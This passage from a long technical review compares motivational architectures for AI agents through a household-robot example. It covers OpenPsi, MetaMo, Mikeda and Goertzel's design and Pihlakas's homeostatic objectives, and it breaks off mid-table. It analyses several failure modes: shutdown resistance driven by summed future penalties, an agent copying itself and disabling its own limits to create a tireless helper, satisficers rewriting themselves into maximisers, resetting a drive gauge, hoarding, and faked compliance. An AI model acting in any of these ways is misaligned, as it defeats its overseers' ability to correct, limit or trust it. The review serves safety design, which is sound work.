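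Drive strength can affect those odds. In one of Wilson and colleagues' simulations, based on an experiment on racial stereotyping, explicit rules had the largest share of control when the honour drive was moderately strong, and a smaller share when it was weaker or stronger. If the robot worked this way, its rules would have less influence when a drive was strongest. A limit that must always hold therefore belongs in the supervisor's filter on actions, which applies after the two levels have made their proposals.

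Sun argues for this design mainly on psychological grounds. People often can't say what need lies behind their behaviour, and linking each need directly to specific actions would be unrealistic, so drives have to act through more specific goals, which can change with the situation while the drives stay the same. Sun's group has simulated many experiments with human participants on skill learning, reasoning and motivation, which gives CLARION better support as a model of human thought than most of its rivals have. But the stereotyping and self-control simulations each centre on a single drive, so they are weak evidence that a robot with a dozen drives would keep them all within bounds.

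### How OpenPsi selects demands and rules

OpenCog stores its knowledge in a large graph called the AtomSpace, which its programs for reasoning, learning and motivation share. OpenPsi is OpenCog's version of Dörner's theory, with some technical ideas from MicroPsi. It represents needs, called "demands", as goals. Each rule links a context and an action to a goal. For example, if there are newspapers on the floor and the robot picks them up, the rooms become tidier.

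The developer ferrouswheel (2019), in *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, started a discussion in which a colleague explained how the program chooses:

1. It tests whether the context of each rule holds.
2. It gives each rule a weight, based on that test, how reliable the rule is, its short-term importance, and the urges of the goals it could serve.
3. It picks a rule, with better odds for higher weights.
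4. It carries out that rule's action.

In this version, the agent chooses a demand and a rule in a single step. A strong demand raises the weight of every rule that serves it, and the agent works on whichever demand the selected rule serves.

Short-term importance measures how much attention the system is currently giving an item, so it brings a milder form of LIDA's competition for attention into the choice. Suppose the program multiplies the factors and picks rules in proportion to the result, and the robot's rules for tidying and fetching water are equally reliable. With equal short-term importance, urges of 0.64 for tidying and 0.50 for fetching water give fetching water 44% of the choices. If tidying has twice the importance, perhaps because the robot has just been doing it, fetching water drops to 28%, even though the resident's need is no smaller.

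Since a rule's weight reflects all the goals it could serve, OpenPsi can favour actions with several benefits, as CLARION does. But its developers found a flaw in how it linked actions to goals. In *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019), ferrouswheel pointed out that the documentation treated an action as achieving every goal associated with it, whichever rule the program had selected. Yet an action's effects depend on context. For example, clearing the table after a meal makes the room tidier and the resident more comfortable, but clearing it during the meal takes away her food. A robot that assumed she was more comfortable in both cases would overrate the action, and might record her need as met just after making it worse.

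Another developer replied that OpenPsi was a mashup of two unrelated things, a mechanism for selecting rules and a "not very good" theory of human psychology. The plan was to separate them. A developer could then test whether the selection mechanism balanced a set of goals without also having to defend a theory of emotion.

The discussion of rule definitions also uncovered a problem with inspecting the rules. The AtomSpace stored a rule's context and action in an unordered list, and OpenPsi kept a private index of which was which. Anyone reading the rules in the AtomSpace saw a random mixture of the two. One argument for explicit motivation is that people can examine it, and this rule format made that harder.

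Published tests of OpenPsi have concentrated on emotion. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, found that simulated agents' emotions could emerge from their interactions with the environment. In *OpenPsi* (2013), Cai, Goertzel and colleagues used the model to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft. In three scenarios, the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances well. They also found signs that an emotion, once triggered, amplifies itself and then stabilises. A stable emotion can still favour one drive, so these results don't test the balance between demands.

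### MetaMo and its two overgoals

MetaMo, which Lian and Goertzel presented in 2025, is a mathematical framework that sits above systems like OpenPsi. Mikeda and Goertzel describe it as combining the agent's goals (G) and its modulators (M) into one state, X = G × M. On each cycle the agent appraises what the situation means for this state (Ψ), then decides what to do (D), so the whole update is F = D ∘ Ψ.

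A designer who analysed goals and modulators separately might miss a feedback loop that involves both, like the one between tidiness and focus in MicroPsi.

Two "overgoals" sit above the ordinary goals. Individuation pulls the agent towards preserving itself, keeping a coherent identity and respecting safety limits. Transcendence pulls it towards exploration, growth and openness to revision. They act on the modulators, so individuation makes the agent more cautious and transcendence more exploratory. Mikeda and Goertzel argue that an agent needs both, because with only individuation it would become rigid and eventually useless, and with only transcendence it would be reckless.

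*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) presents the same tension as one every open-ended intelligence has to balance. The idea comes from a thesis by a researcher known as Weaver. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel contrasts it with the usual practice of reducing everything to expected reward. If bringing the resident hot tea would please her in some circumstances and scald her in others, averaging the two could make the action look about as good as doing nothing. Goertzel would have the agent keep both groups of scenarios in mind, since doing so might lead it to redefine the action, for example by letting the tea cool first.

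This is a good argument against averaging too early. Goertzel makes a more ambitious argument in the same essay about the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. He holds that no open-ended intelligence would do this, because success would destroy it as an individual. But he accepts that such a machine might be possible, and would classify it as a rogue physical process instead of a general intelligence, which would not make it any less dangerous to the people around it.

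The household robot could satisfy both overgoals and still neglect the resident, because neither overgoal refers to her. It could tidy endlessly without threatening its identity, and keep growing by finding better ways to tidy. Individuation also gives the agent a direct concern with its own survival, which Bach deliberately left out of MicroPsi's needs. MetaMo relies on transcendence to keep that concern in check, but transcendence drives the agent to change and doesn't direct it towards other people's needs.

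### Stability without balance

MetaMo's main mathematical requirement is called a contraction condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, where c < 1

Here x and y are two possible motivational states, and d is the distance between them. After one update, that distance must be at most c times what it was before, plus a small allowance ε. With c at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, two states that start 0.4 apart can be at most 0.22 apart after one cycle and 0.13 after two. Over many cycles, this maximum approaches ε ÷ (1 − c), or 0.04.

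This prevents a small disturbance from growing into a large change in behaviour over a few cycles. If a loud noise briefly shifts the robot's motivation, the effect dies away. But the condition only compares states with one another, and doesn't measure how well either serves the agent's needs.

A simple example shows what that leaves open. Let the state be a pair of numbers, the priority of tidying and the priority of attending to the resident, and let the update be

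F(x) = 0.5x + 0.5(1, 0)

For any two states, F(x) − F(y) = 0.5(x − y), so the distance between them halves on every cycle. The update meets the condition with c = 0.5 and no allowance at all. Starting from equal priorities, the robot's state changes like this:

| Cycle | Tidying | Attending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

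The state settles at (1, 0), the only point that the update leaves unchanged, where tidying has all the priority and attending has none. Starting the robot at (0, 1), with all its priority on the resident, gives the same result one cycle later. This stability also keeps tidying dominant, because if someone pushes the robot's priorities back towards the resident, half of the correction disappears on each cycle.

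Replacing (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5) gives an update that is just as stable and settles at equal priorities. Balance therefore depends on where the resting point is, which a designer has to choose separately. Contraction makes that choice easier to check because, when ε is zero and the situation stays the same, there is only one resting point and the agent approaches it from any starting state. A designer who confirms that this point keeps every need in range doesn't have to test each starting state.

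In a real household, the battery runs down and the resident gets thirsty. With a suitable update, these changes move the resting point, so the robot can be stable in MetaMo's sense and still alternate between charging, tidying and fetching water. The update in the example rules this out because (1, 0) stays fixed whatever the needs are.

### A version for conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel's 2026 architecture combines OpenPsi's approach to needs with MetaMo's stability framework, for agents that work mainly through conversation. It leaves out bodily needs and takes most of its other needs from MicroPsi's social and cognitive groups. Its need for legitimacy means staying within ethical and safety limits. It also includes affinity, the quality of the agent's connection with the user, which MicroPsi does not list. Mikeda and Goertzel sketch two agents that share this architecture, a companion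 that guides people through meditation and a research assistant. The companion puts more weight on nurturing and affinity, while the research assistant puts more on competence and reducing uncertainty.

They argue that most conversational agents have no motivational state beyond what is implicit in their prompts and training. In this design, needs are stored variables that affect what the agent does. The agent also picks an abstract action, such as clarifying, empathising or staying silent, before it produces any words. Anyone who wants to know why it acted as it did can look up the needs, the options and the choice. Staying silent can regulate its needs best, such as when a person who is meditating needs a pause. For a household robot, the equivalent would be standing still to let someone pass.

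The target bands could prevent much of the over-tidying. Suppose the robot's designer accepts any tidiness above 0.6, any charge above 0.3 and any level of attending above 0.9. The urges, measured from the edge of each band, would be 0.32 for tidiness, 0 for charge and 0.40 for attending. Attending to the resident now comes first, and the robot stops tidying at 0.6 instead of continuing until the rooms are perfect. Mikeda and Goertzel describe bands in their text, but their equation for urges uses a single target for each need. An agent built from the equation alone would lack this protection.

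### How far an objection reaches

The architecture scores each action against every goal:

score = sum over goals of [weight × (geometric mean of considerations) × (product of (1 − objection))]

A consideration is a reason for the action and an objection is a reason against it, each scored from 0 to 1. With a geometric mean, a high score compensates less for a low one than it would in an ordinary average. If a way of fetching water scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for not spilling, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. An objection of 1 multiplies its term by zero, and Mikeda and Goertzel write that this gives strong objections "veto-like force", especially those about legitimacy or safety.

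How much force an objection has depends on where a designer enters it. Each one belongs to a particular goal, and the rule adds the goals together only after applying the objections. Suppose the robot is cleaning the hall and blocking the resident's way. Tidiness has a weight of 0.8 and legitimacy a weight of 1.0. The robot can carry on or wait:

| Action | Tidiness | Legitimacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
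| Carry on, with the objection under legitimacy only | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Carry on, with the objection under both goals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the robot carries on even though the objection is as strong as it can be, because the objection cancels the legitimacy term but leaves the 0.72 from tidiness. In the second row, the objection cancels everything, so the robot waits.

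A designer might try to fix this by raising the weight of legitimacy. In this example, any weight above 1.2 would make waiting win. But if the robot also has a competence goal with a weight of 0.5, which scores 0.8 for cleaning and 0.1 for waiting, the weight of legitimacy has to exceed 2.07. Every additional goal that cleaning serves raises this threshold. Cleaning is harmful here, and it is harder to stop because it serves several drives at once, which would be an advantage if the action were harmless.

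It is safer to enter serious objections under every goal, or to multiply the whole sum by one minus each objection. Even then, an objection has to be exactly 1 to work as a veto. An objection of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the score, and the action can still win if the alternatives are poor. The designer also needs a safe default for when every action scores zero, because the rule then ties options that are all unacceptable.

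The rule also reduces each action to one number, which is what Goertzel criticised about expected reward. But it keeps the reasons for and against an action separate until the last step, so a log could record that the robot carried on despite a maximum objection.

### When the fast path outweighs a veto

The agent has two ways of choosing, and the scoring rule belongs to the slower one. The slow path weighs the candidate actions against all the goals, while the fast path responds to the most pressing need with little deliberation. Mikeda and Goertzel blend their preferences:

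preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

The value of λ rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation is ambiguous, uncertain or puts legitimacy at risk. A gradual blend avoids abrupt jumps between two styles of behaviour. It also suits someone in distress who can't wait for a long calculation.

But blending can select an option that the slow path has ruled out. Suppose the resident calls for help, and the shortest route to her is through a hall where a child is playing. The fast path gives the hall 0.9 and the longer route 0.1. If the objection is entered under every goal, the slow path gives the hall 0 and the longer route 1. When λ is 0.8, the blended scores are 0.72 for the hall and 0.28 for the longer route. The robot goes through the hall whenever λ is above about 0.56.

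The allowance for risk helps only if the designer makes it strong enough. Mikeda and Goertzel calculate λ by passing this sum through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1:

α × urgency + β × arousal − γ × need for resolution

"Need for resolution" is the pressure to think more carefully. With all three coefficients at 2, urgency at 0.8, arousal at 0.5 and need for resolution at 0.2, λ is 0.90. If noticing the child raises the robot's need for resolution to 0.9, λ falls only to 0.69, and the robot still takes the hall. With γ at 4 instead of 2, λ would fall to 0.27 and the robot would go round.

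A value of λ that works for this hallway might not work for the next emergency. Removing forbidden actions before either path scores them would be more reliable, because no value of λ could then select them. The architecture generates candidate actions in one stage and scores them in the next, so the removal could happen between the two.

### The bounded update

After acting, the agent moves part of the way from its old motivational state to a new target state:

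new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × target state

This α is separate from the coefficient in the previous formula. It lies between 0 and 1, and depends on the overgoals:

α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

Individuation therefore slows change and transcendence speeds it up. With α₀ at 0.2 and β₀ at 0.3, an agent with individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.2 moves 8% of the way on each cycle. With individuation at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.9, it moves 43%.

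At 8%, a single upsetting message can't take over the agent's motivation. But the limit applies to each cycle, not to the total. If the target stays the same for 50 cycles, the agent covers about 98% of the distance to it. A person who keeps pressing a companion for reassurance could gradually make affiliation its main concern without causing a sudden shift. The slow update also delays useful changes. If the resident falls, the robot needs nine cycles to move halfway to its new state, so an emergency response should not have to wait for this update.

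The example that ended with all the priority on tidying is this update with α set to 0.5 and the target always (1, 0). Limiting the size of each step does not prevent one drive from dominating if every step moves priority towards that drive.

### What the design still lacks

Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that their design is only partly formalised and has not been completely implemented or fully validated. They specify what candidate generation should produce in more detail than how it should work. They also say that their representation of values and legitimacy needs more formal work, which matters because how much an objection affects the score depends on where it enters the calculation. They have not finished the mathematical link between the scoring rule and MetaMo's contraction condition.

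Part of the difficulty is that a tiny difference in scores can decide which action a robot takes. Imagine two identical robots whose drives to attend to the resident both score 0.500, while tidying scores 0.501 in one and 0.499 in the other. The first tidies and the second fetches the resident water. Suppose their target states are a distance of 1 apart, and each robot moves 10% of the remaining distance to its own target on every cycle. If they keep making the same choices, they will be 0.1 apart after one cycle, about 0.65 after ten, and eventually almost 1. The contraction condition technically holds, with c at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, but it only limits their long-run distance to 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), which is 1. Small updates therefore slow the divergence without preventing it. A proof would have to show that later choices bring the robots back together, for instance because the first robot's neglect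 of the resident makes her need grow until attending to her outscores tidying.

They also warn that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. They propose keeping records of its states, actions and confidence open to audit. These records would help with a fault such as the misplaced objection, which would show up in the scores, but they would help less if the agent had learned to supply misleading scores.

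The forum notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to a repository with the framework's code and a user guide, but reports no test results. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Zewdu describes moving OpenPsi to MeTTa, the programming language of OpenCog's successor system, Hyperon. The validation data included sets of logical syllogisms, which can test a program's reasoning but not whether one drive crowds out another.

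In *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026), Goertzel reports that he had a small group of agents running from a laptop and revising the details of their own goals. He extends the contraction idea to goals that recover after damage, and proposes deleting a goal in a test copy of an agent to measure how quickly the goal returns. He expected to run these experiments soon. They would measure how firmly an agent holds one goal, so a tidying goal that had come to dominate might score very well.

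## Does satiation keep a drive within bounds?

Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) make a broader case for target bands like Mikeda and Goertzel's in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. This forum post condenses ideas Roland Pihlakas had been publishing since 2017. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, trace the underlying concept to the physiologists Claude Bernard, who stressed in 1878 that the body keeps its internal environment constant, and Cannon, who introduced the word "homeostasis" about fifty years later.

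### Pihlakas's argument

A homeostatic agent has a target for each objective, whereas a maximiser gains from more of whatever it values, however much it already has. Pihlakas considers homeostasis stricter than "mild optimisation" because a homeostatic agent actively avoids excess, while a mild optimiser only avoids trying too hard.

The agent also has several objectives and must meet all of them. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink, and clearing the table twice does not make up for leaving the resident thirsty. Once every objective is close to its target, the agent rests. If someone asks it for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and does not look for further improvements.

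Satiation should also make the agent easier to switch off. A maximiser has a reason to resist shutdown because shutdown ends its gains, while an agent with every objective on target has little to gain by staying on. Pihlakas proposes that the agent should assume people may change its targets, which makes long-range planning for the current ones less worthwhile. Its objectives would also include being agreeable and not harming its operators, though it could still offer a few honest counterarguments.

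Pihlakas has used homeostatic objectives in workforce-planning software for about 15 years. This is good evidence that such objectives can balance competing demands, but weak evidence about whether a system that has them would resist shutdown, because a scheduling program cannot.

### Why returns fall near a target

Pihlakas suggests scoring the agent by its squared deviations from its targets:

score = −(sum over objectives of [weight × (level − target)²])

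For the household robot, the three penalties equal the urges from MicroPsi's formula, so the score is −0.922. But an agent that uses this score compares actions by how much each would improve the total, not by the size of each penalty.

Raising tidiness from 0.2 to 0.3 improves the score by 0.12, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 improves it by only 0.008. If raising any need's level by 0.1 takes the same effort, the robot tidies until tidiness reaches 0.4. Another 0.1 of tidiness would then improve the score by 0.088, while 0.1 of attending would improve it by 0.09, so the robot attends to the resident instead. Pihlakas applies the same reasoning to safety checks, because an agent with an unlimited demand for proof that it had done no harm might use all its resources on checking.

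The best possible score is zero, which supports Pihlakas's claim that the stakes are bounded. But the worst score has no limit unless the scale does, so an agent that expects a very large deviation can still have a strong reason to take drastic action.

### Satiation, homeostasis and diminishing returns

People often confuse satiation, homeostasis and diminishing returns, which give different results once an agent has enough. Suppose a robot keeps bottled water in the kitchen, with a target of 10 bottles. With satiation alone, the urge to buy water falls to zero at 10 bottles and stays there. With homeostasis, having more than 10 also creates an urge to get rid of some. With diminishing returns and no target, each bottle is worth less than the one before but still worth something.

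The table shows how one more bottle changes the robot's score. The satiation and homeostasis columns use the square of one-tenth of the distance from the target, and the last column uses the natural logarithm of the number of bottles.

| Bottles in the kitchen | Satiation | Homeostasis | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.41 | +0.03 |

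Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for things with no natural target, such as money. They help as long as another action would benefit the agent more. But when its other needs are on target, a gain of 0.03 is enough to keep it buying water.

The architectures differ in which of these mechanisms they have:

| Architecture | Does satisfying a need weaken its urge? | Does it correct excess? |
|---|---|---|
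| Soar and ACT-R | Only if the rules or rewards make it happen | Only if someone writes a rule for it |
| MicroPsi, 2012 version | Yes | Yes, through the absolute deviation |
| MicroPsi, 2019 version | Yes | No |
| LIDA | Only if the trigger for the feeling goes away | No general mechanism |
| CLARION | Yes, down to the baseline, if the deficit tracks success | No |
| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | Yes | The text describes bands, but the equation has a single target |

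The 2019 version of MicroPsi limits the shortfall to between 0 and 1 before squaring it, so a level above the target counts as no shortfall. After enough visits to the resident, the robot no longer has an urge to visit her. But if it has visited so often that she is exhausted, the formula does not make it stay away for longer than usual. Some other need, such as a need to let her rest, would have to do that.

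MicroPsi, CLARION and OpenPsi all measure needs as shortfalls, so their formulas don't cover goods that are always worth having more of. Dörner's logarithm slows the growth of a neglected need, but it does not reduce the value of stockpiling whatever satisfies that need.

### Shutdown and the horizon

An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it counts the results of its actions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down sooner necessarily sets the goal back. Many homeostatic drives are like this, because the agent has to keep operating to hold a level near its target.

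Suppose all the robot's needs are on target and the resident's daughter wants to switch it off for eight hours, during which tidiness will fall by 0.05 an hour. If the robot considers only its present levels, it assigns no penalty to the shutdown. If it adds up the weighted squared deviation for each hour, the penalty is about 0.41. The penalty for a 24-hour shutdown is about 8.9, because the deviations grow and squaring magnifies them.

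If the robot's penalty for disobeying her is 1, it accepts the eight-hour shutdown and resists the longer one. A designer who tested only overnight shutdowns would conclude that it was easy to switch off. Pihlakas's argument works for a task that ends, such as making 100 paperclips and handing them over, or for an agent that doesn't count what happens while it is off. It may not work for an agent that has to keep a house tidy.

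### The tireless helper

A commenter on Pihlakas's post raised a different objection, using the example of an AI that wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, so every thought and action is slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and trained model, and disable the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of having the right number of paperclips to 99.99%, then 99.9999%. The commenter compared this to a person who can't concentrate at work and takes a stimulant.

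Pihlakas's agents stop working on a goal because they have other needs, not to save effort. A commenter thought this made no difference, because an agent could turn to another need, such as eating, while its helper carried on with the first task, such as building a fortress.

The squared penalty can make this problem worse. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a standard formalisation of homeostatic regulation, in which the agent minimises the expected distance between its internal state and a setpoint. Because the distance is an expectation, even unlikely losses count. At 99.99% certainty, a 0.01% chance of losing all 100 paperclips has an expected squared penalty of 0.0001 × 100², or 1, the same as being certain to end up one paperclip short. At 99.9999%, the penalty falls to 0.01. Squaring therefore gives the agent very little reason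 to make the last missing paperclip, but more reason to guard against losing the whole bin. A penalty for excess would stop the agent from making a 101st paperclip, but not from guarding the first 100.

Pihlakas agreed that an agent might build such a helper, and noted that people might do the same out of laziness. The reply treats homeostasis as one of several properties that a safe agent needs, not as sufficient by itself. It then disputes the example on several grounds:

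- The helper is not free, and a powerful agent should not have a single objective in the first place.
- The main agent is responsible for whatever its helper does, and should not set loose a helper that runs out of control.
- A properly built helper would recognise diminishing returns, so at some point it would stop building walls and do something else.
- It would also take account of the main agent's other needs, which the walls might harm. The main agent might consider those side effects before starting the helper.
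- Homeostasis means aiming for a target, not being lazy or careless in everything.
- A request for 100 paperclips rarely means that 100 must stay in the bin forever. Someone will probably collect them, and the request serves some deeper purpose.

The last point is the strongest because it changes the goal from maintaining a quantity to finishing a task. The points about responsibility and proper construction describe how an agent ought to behave, but the targets do not make it behave that way. Suppose the household robot asks an online agent to keep the rooms tidy, and the agent cancels the resident's parcels because they bring in clutter. The robot will take this harm into account only if one of its needs covers her parcels and it learns what happened to them.

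*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a similar objection. Even an agent that doesn't mind work may find it about as easy to build a hard-working servant as to do the job itself. The page also notes that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied, so adding needs gives it more ways to be left unsatisfied. It predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial change that would not last in a superintelligent system. This forecast is based on how simple different kinds of planning seem to be, and the page reports no experiment testing it.

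### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold, whether or not it is the best. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. The argument rests on an inequality:

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

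A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected amount of what it values, such as paperclips. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected amount reaches a threshold, so a maximiser can be expected to produce at least as many paperclips. If reaching the threshold requires a complicated plan but rewriting its own code is simple, the satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the rest.

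In the discussion under the post, BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, the satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she wins eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins the toss, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. A satisficer would have to take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she first rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and could expect nine.

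The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable option for a satisficer, not that satisficers generally prefer it. The definition does not determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Commenters pointed out that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that if staying a satisficer were always enough to meet the threshold, the agent would never get anything done.

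One commenter proposed putting the limit inside U, so that paperclips beyond nine add nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser of a bounded quantity. It has no use for a tenth paperclip, but it can still gain by obsessively counting the ones it has.

Several thresholds do not avoid the problem either, because Armstrong could combine them into one:

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

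Here N₁ and N₂ are the thresholds, and the agent has to keep the smaller of the two margins above zero. A commenter suggested that an agent with hundreds of needs could less easily neglect something people care about. That seems right for harms that would leave one of those needs unmet. A robot that also needs quiet, privacy and the resident's comfort has fewer ways to protect a tidy room than one that needs only tidiness.

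A household robot that can't edit its code or start other programs can't do what Armstrong describes. MicroPsi and CLARION also compare the strength of motives or goals instead of accepting the first one above a threshold. Armstrong's argument matters more when a robot built on either architecture can write software or hire other agents.

### Resetting the gauge

An agent can also satisfy a drive by changing the measurement. The household robot could raise its recorded tidiness by pointing its camera at a tidy corner instead of tidying. Designers might expect a bounded reward to discourage this, since the agent can collect only a fixed amount. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested that assumption on agents learning to solve small grid puzzles.

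The agents had three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and could grow over time. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward from satiation was the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Because the drive can't be negative, no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 from satiation.

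Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. In a task where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The cap limited how much reward the agents could get from the reset button, but the button still disrupted learning. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and only 1 of 20 with the satiation reward and a reset button. The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they failed because they had not learned the task, not because resetting gave more reward than solving it. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that at least one way of solving it earned more than 0.75 on every layout. The best solutions that used the reset action involved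 one or two resets and still finished the task.

A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. The experiment used simple worlds and one learning algorithm, so a designer can't use these results to set the penalty for a household robot. They do show that a cap alone is not enough to keep a drive serving its purpose.

### Drives that cannot be filled

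Satiation works only if the agent can get close to its target. A robot with a need to reduce uncertainty may never get close, because it can't predict everything the resident will do. Suppose its certainty can't rise above 0.7, the need has a weight of 1, and the robot uses MicroPsi's squared formula without urgency. The urge then never falls below 0.09. When every other need is above 0.7, the robot investigates the house, so it never reaches the rest that Pihlakas describes.

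If certainty can't rise above 0.3, the urge never falls below 0.49. Any other need of the same weight then has to fall below 0.3 before it can take control, which could be too late for the battery. Pihlakas compares such an objective to a "negative utility monster", which takes all the agent's attention because it is always the furthest from its target. The remedy is triage, in which the agent gives up an objective that it could achieve only by sacrificing the others. A designer could also set a reachable target or use Bach's weighting, which gives less weight to uncertainty about unimportant things.

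Some curiosity rewards have no target. Metoyer describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which a curious agent could change the channel on a "noisy TV". The TV drastically slowed learning, although agents sometimes still learned the task. A need for novelty can be satisfied for a day and return the next morning, so it is bounded at any moment but not over the agent's lifetime.

Satisfying most of an agent's drives can leave it acting on one that leads to harm. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, as long as developers don't catch them behaving dangerously. The systems would then have less to gain from subverting their developers. But if 90% of an AI's motivation were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious and harmful, satisfying the easy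 part would leave the harmful part to direct its behaviour, though the AI might still be unusually afraid of getting caught. In a small version of this effect, Volkmer and Alsabah's simulated agents attacked their neighbours because competence was their only unmet need.

### Preparing for shortages

An agent that waits until a need is urgent may act too late, so a useful robot has to anticipate its needs. Biologists call regulation that includes such anticipation "allostasis". Bettinger and Friston (2023) note in *Conceptual Foundations of Physiological Regulation incorporating the Free Energy Principle* that researchers have placed homeostasis within this broader framework since the late 1990s. Anticipation helps the robot recharge before a long job, but also gives it a reason to hoard resources.

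Suppose the robot has to keep the resident from running out of water, and there is a 10% chance that a delivery will fail and leave her without any. Each day's supply in reserve cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was. If the penalty for running out is 1, the first day's reserve is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. The returns fall quickly but never reach zero. If there is no penalty for storing water, the robot keeps adding to the reserve. With a penalty of 0.001 per day's supply, it stops after two.

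The resident's thirst is bounded in this example, but the stock of bottles is only a means of preventing thirst and has no target of its own. A designer could set a target for the stock, as in the earlier example with 10 bottles. The robot might then secure the resident's supply by placing standing orders with several shops, which the limit on bottles does not cover.

Pihlakas acknowledges that money and guarantees against future risks can be unbounded objectives, and relies on diminishing returns and competing needs to limit them. This works when hoarding harms a need the agent represents. If the agent stores its hoard in a neighbour's cupboards and none of its needs covers the neighbour's interests, it registers no harm from storing it there.

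### Limits on certainty, horizon and delegation

Satiation can make an agent safe only if the designer limits how certain the agent tries to be, how far into the future it counts deviations, and what it can hand over to others.

A limit on certainty could treat every probability above 99% as equally good. In the water example, one day's reserve reduces the risk to 1%, so the robot would stop there even if storage were free. The guard around the paperclips would lose its value too. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that aim for a target expected value of some variable instead of maximizing it. That removes the reward for pushing past the target, but a gamble can still meet it. If the target is 100 paperclips, a coin toss between 0 and 200 has the right expected value. The designer would therefore have to limit the spread of outcomes as well, or set the target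 on the probability of success.

A shorter horizon gives the robot less reason to hoard and less reason to avoid shutdown. MicroPsi's urgency formula is similar in that it gives no weight to deadlines further away than its constant k. But if the horizon is too short, the robot won't charge before a long job. A designer could instead have the robot plan as far ahead as its work requires, but not count deviations that occur after an authorised shutdown. The tidying it would miss would then give it no reason to resist the daughter's request.

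Delegation is harder to limit because helpers take many forms. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes penalising an agent for creating other agents that do not accept correction, or that could create further agents that do not. It does not settle which actions count as creating an agent, but suggests that for now designers could count training a neural network on a goal that resists correction. That test would miss the commenter's helper, since the lazy AI only copies an existing model and disables some code. A helper that accepts correction could also work without limit until someone corrected it. The restriction would have to cover copies, hired services and ordinary programs, and hold all of them to the main agent's limits on certainty and horizon.

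How much these limits matter depends on what the agent can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) identify conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, and argue that avoiding it then requires constraining the agent's capabilities. A sum of squared deviations is also a fixed objective about outcomes, so giving an agent targets may not be enough to exempt it from their argument. Another commenter on Pihlakas's post supported homeostatic designs specifically for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. A robot that can only drive, carry and dock comes close to that description. If the same robot has a payment account and permission to run code online, its designer can no longer rely on it stopping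 once its battery is full and the room is tidy.

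## Which ways of combining drives leave some of them unserved?

Limits on certainty, horizon and delegation restrain each drive separately. The robot also needs a rule for combining its drives when a plan helps one and harms another, and some rules let it neglect the same drive again and again. Suppose the household robot starts an afternoon with charge at 0.6, tidiness at 0.2 and attending at 0.5. It has to commit to one of two plans, which would leave the levels like this:

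| Plan | Charge | Tidiness | Attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean all afternoon | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B: fetch water, then tidy a little | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With a weight of 1 on every drive, six common rules give these results:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
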